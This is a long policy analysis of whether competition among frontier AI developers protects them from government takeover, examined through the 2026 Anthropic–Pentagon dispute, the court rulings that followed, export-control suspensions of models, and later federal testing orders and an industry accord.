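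It also matters when a government approves a second supplier. If it starts only after a quarrel with the first, it has no substitute for the six months that approval takes, even if the second supplier's model is better. A government that keeps two suppliers approved at all times can switch in days. This would protect the developers from seizure more than narrowing the gap between their models by another few points, and it would also make each of them easier to drop.

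### Whether the market can support several developers

If training a model becomes expensive enough, only one company may be able to afford it. This is one of three arguments that a single Western project is inevitable. Forethought answers all three in an appendix to its comparison of one project with several.

Forethought argues that if AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs, so a second company has a reason to enter. If revenue is $300 billion and each developer spends $100 billion on training, the market has room for three. Rising costs would therefore reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought adds that competition may produce enough new ideas to pay for the duplicated spending, and that antitrust law discourages monopoly.

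The test assumes that total revenue stays the same when rivals enter. If two developers cut their prices to win customers, and their combined revenue fell from $300 billion to $180 billion, each would get $90 billion and neither would cover its costs. The price cuts of late 2026 show that competition can push prices down, but not that it has left any developer unable to pay for training. A company like Google can also fund its AI from its other businesses for years, so it could keep competing even when the test implies that it couldn't.

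The protection that competition gives developers could weaken well before only one remained, because with fewer developers the government would be less likely to find one that accepted its terms.

A large advantage in computing power can produce only a short lead. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about tenfold and the resulting lead at about seven months. The gap in computing power between American developers is probably much smaller than tenfold. If computing power were all that separated them, they would tend to stay within a few months of each other.

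### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer whose AI does research could use each model to build the next one faster. If its rivals' models were not good enough for this, a small lead would grow. This is the usual explanation of how one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It is also the second argument for inevitability that Forethought considers.

Anthropic tries to track the automation of AI research with its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether the company is increasing its lead over rivals.

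The share of the work that Claude does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose that the 26% were a share of the time that research takes, and that each task had to wait for the one before it. Even if Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up becomes large only when very little is left for people to do. At 95%, under the same assumptions, research would go 20 times as fast.

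Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. In an invented example of such a loop, a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another 6%, which produces another 3.6%, and the shrinking improvements add up to 25%. If each improvement instead produced another at least as large, the improvements would continue indefinitely. The weaker loop still helps the leading developer, but it does not by itself produce a runaway lead.

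If AI progress speeds up for everyone, a rival that stays the same number of weeks behind the leader will fall further behind in ability. At the present rate, a rival seven weeks behind is about two points behind on Epoch's index. If progress became ten times as fast, a seven-week lag would be about 19 points, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A developer that is a good enough substitute today could therefore become a poor one, even if it performs no worse than before.

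The public might not notice at first if one developer pulled far ahead. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four tests, and developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, for example, so outsiders could not evaluate it independently. A developer that used its strongest model only for its own research could be far ahead while its products were about as good as everyone else's. Its rivals might be hiding progress too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than it looks. But officials will act on the gap they see, and government testers may see a model before the public does.

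Forethought takes the danger of a decisive strategic advantage seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. They could have outside inspectors watch how the leader trains and uses its models. They could also make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, so that it could neither keep their abilities for itself nor charge monopoly prices. A third measure is the rule that the leader must sell rivals the parameters of its weaker models. Because the cut-off for that rule depends on computing power rather than a date, it would still work if years of progress took only months.

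Forethought believes that such measures, done well, could make the risk very low, though the leader would still be extremely powerful. But sharing parameters gives spies more places to steal them from, and a government worried about dangerous abilities may not want five companies to have them instead of one. Somebody also has to enforce the rules against the leader, which will be easier before it gets far ahead.

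The third argument for inevitability is that national security will bring the government in. Forethought replies that contracts and partnerships could be enough. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a different outcome. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research and gets ahead. China steals one of its models, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Officials later consider using the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.

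OpenBrain's American competitors don't protect it in this scenario. The government is worried about China's progress, so it wants the competitors' computing power more than their models. The scenario is fiction and doesn't prove what officials would do. It does suggest that competition could stop protecting the leading developer once its model is so much more useful for research that a chip would do more for research in the leader's hands than in a rival's.

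### How large a lead would be too large

The access formula can be turned into a rough estimate in months. Suppose a takeover stops the leader from improving, because its researchers leave or spend their time on lawyers and security checks. The seized model then stays ahead only until a willing rival reaches the same level. If the lead is L months and the government needs T months before it can use the model, its advantage lasts L − T months.

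Suppose T is three months, which is a guess. A lead of seven weeks, the median time at the top of Epoch's index, would end before the government could use it. Mythos's lead of about four months over GPT-5.5 in hacking would give the government about one month to use it. A five-month lead, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic had over Google in June, would give it two months, and a seven-month lead would give it four. Transformer argues that a seven-month lead over China is critical because it gives the United States time to strengthen its defences. If American officials value a domestic developer's lead in the same way, the argument that competition protects developers starts to fail when one leads by around half a year.

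That threshold could be lower in a war, when a single month of better hacking might justify a takeover. It would also be lower if officials needed only a copy of the model, which they might obtain in days. When no rival is approved for secret work, L has to include the time needed to approve one. Two developers with equal scores can then be six months apart for the government's purposes, which is long enough that a takeover might be worthwhile.

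If AI research became ten times as fast, a three-week lead would contain as much improvement as a seven-month lead does now. That lead might be far more valuable to the government, but the government would have only three weeks to use it before a rival caught up, unless it could keep the seized company's research going. A takeover would then make sense mainly if AI systems did most of the research, because they could not resign as human researchers could.

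## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms. It was the only AI supplier inside the Pentagon's classified systems, but it had several close rivals. The dispute is the closest existing test of whether competition protects a developer. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She drew on emails, internal memos and sworn statements, and neither side disputed most of the facts she set out.

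### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This head start helps explain why Claude was still the only model on classified systems in February 2026, even though rival models had similar scores on public tests.

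Anthropic's terms for national security work were looser than its commercial ones. They let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

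In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses" on its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a use could be legal and still be what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

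Officials objected to needing a company's permission. Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage terms, but having to call a supplier during an operation would be a real burden.

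Accounts still differ on how much Anthropic refused. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin, however, found that only the two prohibitions remained in dispute. If Michael's description is accurate, the Pentagon would have given up more by accepting Anthropic's terms than Lin's ruling suggests.

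On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

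### Whether the Defense Production Act could have compelled Anthropic

Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other. Using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger to it.

The Act also gives alternative suppliers a limited role. Section 101(a) lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, without having to show that nobody else could do the work. Section 101(b) sets a stricter test for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

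Rivals would matter a lot under the stricter test, because it would be hard to call Claude scarce after Hegseth had said he could choose from many other vendors. Supplying software to the military also doesn't reduce the supply for civilians, unless computing power is short. But Hegseth wanted one company to serve one customer, so he would probably have relied on section 101(a), where this argument would matter little.

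Anthropic could have argued instead that the government was demanding a product the company did not sell. Commerce Department rules under the Act allow a supplier to reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that Claude without the two prohibitions was the same software under a different contract. That reply would have been weaker if Claude had been trained to refuse certain tasks, since the government would then have needed Anthropic to build a new version. No court ruled on these arguments, because the government did not carry out the threat.

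### Exclusion with a six-month delay

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company.

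But the military still needed Claude for a while, and the government threatened to compel Anthropic's help even while excluding the company. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months to replace Claude, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

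On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would have ended on 1 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity, nearly seven months after the order. The lawsuits may explain some of the difference. Still, six or seven months is a long time to depend on a supplier the government has banned.

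The Pentagon may have used the designation to punish Anthropic while still hoping to keep Claude. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", although his memo supporting the designation had called Anthropic a "hostile party". Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

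### How rival developers and their staff responded

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Earlier that month, officials had told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace, but that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Those companies could see what might happen if they refused the Pentagon's terms, and each knew that the others might accept them.

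An invented example shows why a government might value this effect. Suppose three rivals each have a 60% chance of accepting its terms, and decide independently. There is about a 94% chance that at least one accepts, but only a 22% chance that all three do. If punishing Anthropic raises each rival's chance to 80%, those figures rise to 99% and 51%. The punishment therefore helps a government much more if it wants several suppliers, as Michael said he did, than if it needs only one.

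OpenAI later amended its agreement to add wording against domestic surveillance, and its stated limits are now close to the two that Anthropic had refused to drop. If these limits are as strong as they look, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. But if they only restate existing law, OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected.

In a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published in March, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". He also claimed that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Amodei was not an impartial judge of the contract, since the competitor that signed it had just taken his company's place. But politics could explain why the Pentagon treated two companies with similar stated limits so differently.

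Some of the rivals' employees took Anthropic's side. In addition to the letter from Google and OpenAI employees, a group from the two companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties could discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly. Technology trade associations also filed briefs, and associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

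Dean Ball and Dwarkesh Patel both criticised the government's conduct in public and joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so neither is a neutral commentator on the case.

This support did not reduce the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, because a company could keep fulfilling a contract that its employees disagreed with. But it suggests that Anthropic's competitors shared an interest in limiting what the government could do to any one company, even as they competed for the work Anthropic had lost.

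### What the two supply-chain laws require

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. Congress first passed it in 2010 out of concern that attackers could exploit the global market in computer equipment. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives federal agencies a similar power.

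Before using either law, the government must determine that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The second condition concerns whether the Pentagon could reduce the risk in other ways, such as testing each new model before using it or ending the contract, not whether other companies sell a similar product.

Rivals still affect the answer, because ending a contract is a reasonable solution only if someone else can do the work. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which made it harder to justify anything harsher than buying from them. A company with no rivals would have a harder time arguing that the government could have just stopped using its product. If courts apply the condition strictly, competition can help protect a developer from punishment as well as from seizure.

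The laws differ mainly in whose actions count as a risk. Section 3252 covers the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and this wording helped the Pentagon win one of the cases.

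### Two courts, two results

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced. The administration then removed its labels from Anthropic and let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

The section 4713 designation remained in effect. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic could therefore work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk explained.

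Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years while officials praised its work and gave it security clearances. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the disagreement became public. One business day after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote the memo justifying it. He gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

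Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. She reasoned that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like the covert sabotage that section 3252 describes. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing showed that the Pentagon had considered any. It could have removed Claude under ordinary procurement rules, with Anthropic's help. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

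On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to Mondaq, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military did with it, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The majority also accepted that no less restrictive alternative would work. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent addressed whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

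| Question | Judge Lin on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might secretly sabotage a system | Any person, even without hostile intent |
| Were milder measures unavailable? | The Pentagon claimed so without considering any | The Pentagon had shown enough |
| Did its procedural failures matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |
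| What prompted the designation? | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The wording of the two laws explains the first difference, but not the disagreements about milder measures and motive, since both courts were judging the same events. The government's best argument on motive is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the penalties came only after it refused the contract term. But Anthropic refused the term and criticized the government publicly at almost the same time, so the timing alone can't show which one prompted the penalties. Lin also reasoned that accepting the new terms would not have removed the fear the government described in court, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

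Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology that missions depend on. The concern is reasonable, but it is strongest when the military has no replacement ready. A second approved supplier would reduce it without the need to designate the first one.

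The D.C. Circuit's interpretation could affect other developers too. National Law Review notes that the government might use section 4713 against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the government might be able to exclude many of them. Exclusion would then be an easy way to punish whichever developer held out, provided that another was willing to take its place. Excluding all of them at once would be much less useful, because the Pentagon would have nobody to buy from.

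Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had made a law aimed at hostile foreign actors presumptively apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

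Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for such a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the section 4713 designation remained in force, while Lin's injunction still blocked the wider bans.

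### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that it estimated the full set of penalties would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin noted that the government had not rebutted these estimates. Her injunction stopped most of the penalties before anyone could see their full effect.

Before the injunction, more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work had nothing to do with weapons. The partner gave up Claude to protect its government business, which is easier for a contractor to do when a competing model is good enough.

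Despite the dispute, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This was about 400 times the maximum value of its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The shares fell the next day, when Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, but they had already dropped well below their first-day peak.

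Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers who did not care about the Pentagon's terms. A developer that relied on military contracts for half its income would have been in a much weaker position, even with the same number of rivals. Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors was dangerous because it threatened Anthropic's business with those other customers as well as the Pentagon contract. The courts protected Anthropic from the ban, and might have done so even if the company had had no competitors.

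The listing also suggests that investors did not expect a seizure soon. But they were buying after a judge had blocked the harshest penalties, so their confidence is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the ban alone.

### Why the government kept using Mythos

On 7 April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. News reports from around the same time said the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was using a model from a company that Michael had called an "unacceptable national security threat". In May Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and fix software weaknesses.

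Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. That interest also suggests that officials' treatment of Anthropic depended on how easily they could replace each product. The Pentagon excluded Claude from work that it expected other models to take over, while the government kept seeking access to Mythos, which had advantages that rivals could not yet match.

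Anthropic had offered Mythos willingly, and defensive cybersecurity involved neither of the uses the company had refused, so the government had no need to compel anything. Anthropic's better treatment where it was further ahead therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that a large lead makes a takeover more likely.

On 3 September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. A developer with supporters in some agencies may be safer than one that deals with a single buyer, but that protection would disappear if the president decided the matter himself.

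### What one case can show

The main outcome fits Patel's view that a government with willing suppliers has little reason to override one company's property rights. Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it, pointed to his other vendors, and then chose exclusion. His remark about other vendors is some evidence that rivals influenced the choice. But he made it during a negotiation, when he had strong reason to make Anthropic feel replaceable, and other officials were admitting that Claude would be hard to replace.

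The competition argument is worse at explaining why the government went beyond cancelling the contract. The government had other vendors, but it still threatened to compel Anthropic and tried to cut it off from military contractors. These actions fit better with Thompson's view that the state will not tolerate a private company that defies it on military matters. The effect on talks with other developers also fits that view, although Anthropic had still not given in by December.

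If Lin is right about the motive, neither argument fully explains the government's behaviour. A government that punishes a company for criticising it is trying to control speech, not to get access to a model or keep a capability from spreading. Competition offers little protection from such punishment, because rivals make the critic easier to replace.

The absence of a seizure is by itself weak evidence for Patel's view, because seizures are rare. Suppose someone thought Patel's and Thompson's views equally likely before the dispute. The chance that the government would not seize Anthropic might have been 95% if Patel is right, and still 80% if Thompson is right, given the legal risks and the threat of losing staff. Seeing no seizure would then raise confidence in Patel's view only from 50% to about 54%. These numbers are invented, but the shift will be small whenever both views make a seizure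 unlikely.

There is also no comparable case of a developer without rivals, so nobody knows whether the government would have seized Anthropic if OpenAI, Google and xAI had not existed, or whether the courts, the cost and the prospect of losing staff would have deterred it anyway. The Pentagon may not have urgently needed the two uses that Anthropic refused. Amodei said that Anthropic's limits had never stopped the Pentagon's work, and if he was right, officials had little reason to take over the company to gain access. They were defending a principle about who decides, and they could do that by excluding the company.

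A refusal over something that only one developer could provide would be a much harder test. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos from the NSA and no rival had a comparable model, officials would have to accept its terms, do without the model or compel the company to supply it. They did not face that choice in 2026 because Anthropic refused only where the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

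## Government measures that reach every leading developer

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other developers were willing to do the work. But most of what the American government did about AI in 2026 affected those other developers as well. The invented example about denying others a dangerous capability offers a possible reason. Once half a dozen companies have the capability, it makes more sense for a government to set one rule for all of them than to take over each one. If real governments reason this way, having more developers should lead to control that covers more companies but is less severe. The events of 2026 can test this only roughly, because officials rarely say whether the number of developers affected a decision.

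### From testing agreements to an executive order

Government testing spread through the industry by separate agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked since 2024 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers took part voluntarily, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

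Some officials wanted more than this after Anthropic revealed in April how good Mythos was at finding weaknesses in computer networks. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review mandatory, and a draft that President Trump rejected in May would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried that the order would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Media reports cited in Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* say that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had also raised objections with him personally.

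Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, binds federal agencies, but developers can choose whether to take part. The NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers that take part give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and officials help choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

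Competition may help explain why the review became shorter. Models that take the lead on Epoch AI's index keep it for a median of about seven weeks, so a 90-day review could easily last longer than a model's lead. If only one developer accepted such a review, its model might be out of date by the time customers could buy it. A 30-day review is easier to accept, especially if it runs alongside the developer's own testing.

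But the reported reasons for weakening the order were rivalry with China and a wish to avoid burdening the industry, not how close the American developers were to one another. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day limit as a compromise between officials who put national security first and officials who opposed regulation. A single American developer with a strong Chinese rival could have made much the same case for a short review.

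The number of developers also has no effect on which models the order covers, because the threshold depends on what a model can do. When a second developer's model crosses it, the government reviews both developers.

The order also gives officials some influence over individual companies. It contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners and creates no rights a developer could enforce in court. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that this could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

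### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted against one company, Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. On 12 June, Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

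The directive relied on export-control law, which lets the government require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that American controls had previously focused on the chips and tools behind AI.

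The report that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon develops its own models and hosts Claude, so it is both a competitor and a partner of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that its researchers meant to harm Anthropic, but the case shows one way a crowded industry can help a government control it, since more companies have the skill to find faults in each other's products.

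Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic called it minor and said the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

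The directive did not affect any other company's models. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same ability that had alarmed the government, and Anthropic kept selling its older Claude models. These alternatives probably made the directive easier to issue. A business that lost Fable could buy another strong model the same day, so most of the harm fell on Anthropic. If Fable had been the only good model, switching it off would have disrupted every business that relied on AI, and officials might have hesitated. Competition makes it easier for a government to ban a developer's product, just as it makes it easier to cancel the developer's contract.

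Fortune (2026) reported that after two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers could use Fable again the next day.

Lutnick's letter set conditions that Anthropic had agreed to. According to DW, the company would look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A brief restriction on two products therefore left the government with some influence over Anthropic's future models.

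### The same treatment for OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were off the market. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was now happening with all models "of that caliber". The request suggests that officials were not interested only in punishing Anthropic, since that would have given them no reason to slow OpenAI down.

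| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Days after public release | Before release |
| How | An export-control directive | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Delay before the public had access | 18 days | 13 days |

The delays were similar, which suggests that the models' capabilities mattered more than who had made them. The government kept supervising Anthropic even though a rival had an equally capable model, and it supervised the rival too.

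The government used different methods with the two companies, though. OpenAI could serve some customers throughout and never received a directive. Its discussions with officials about the release, which began before the Fable dispute, may have helped. But Anthropic had also worked with the government before its launch, so early contact alone does not explain the difference. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials less patient with it. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference was due to politics.

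Officials gave conflicting public accounts of whether the government was approving releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.6 received what a source called a green light for wide release, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and that all the testing was voluntary. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer during OpenAI's limited launch.

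A developer could legally have refused such a request. But to OpenAI, it may have looked as if Anthropic had just lost its best product for resisting one. A long suspension is more damaging when a developer has close rivals, because customers who leave may not come back. OpenAI accepted the process as the quickest way to a wider release, but said it did not want it to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

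Anthropic also had reason to cooperate. When its models returned, it promised to give the government access to future models before release. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating weaknesses in a model's safeguards by severity, which it hoped would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. Bove notes that Anthropic was racing OpenAI to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at any time. A shared standard would make another surprise less likely and put Anthropic's rivals under the same obligations.

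Applying the June directive's standard to every company would have been much harder. Anthropic thought it would "essentially halt" all new releases by frontier developers, because nobody can make safeguards that work perfectly. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the general point is sound. A government can remove one product for 18 days with little harm to the economy, but removing every comparable product would leave its own agencies and businesses without them. A standard for every company therefore must be one most developers can meet. This partly supports the idea that having more developers makes government controls less strict, as well as extending them to more companies.

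### Rules that only the large companies have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, as promised in the June order, but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the framework, while most open-source developers had not seen it. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to release it.

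In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the framework a "de facto" licensing system, a description that fits what happened to GPT-5.6 better than it fits the text of the June order.

Secret rules that apply to every developer could also reduce the number of developers. A company that knows what the government will test can prepare and plan its launch date, but a newcomer that has not seen the rules risks an unexpected delay, which may alarm investors. The newcomer may then give up or sell itself to a larger company. The number of developers may therefore be a result of government control as well as a cause, which simply counting developers and measures would not show.

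### The accord and the task force

The White House took a milder approach on 29 September, when it signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with the five American frontier developers and Nvidia. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said at the time that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

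The accord is one page long. Each company promises four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe:

- controls during training and deployment that look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and stop models from getting into systems they should not enter;
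- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems;
- an outside auditor that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

At a meeting on 3 December, the government and the companies agreed that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January, CNA reported.

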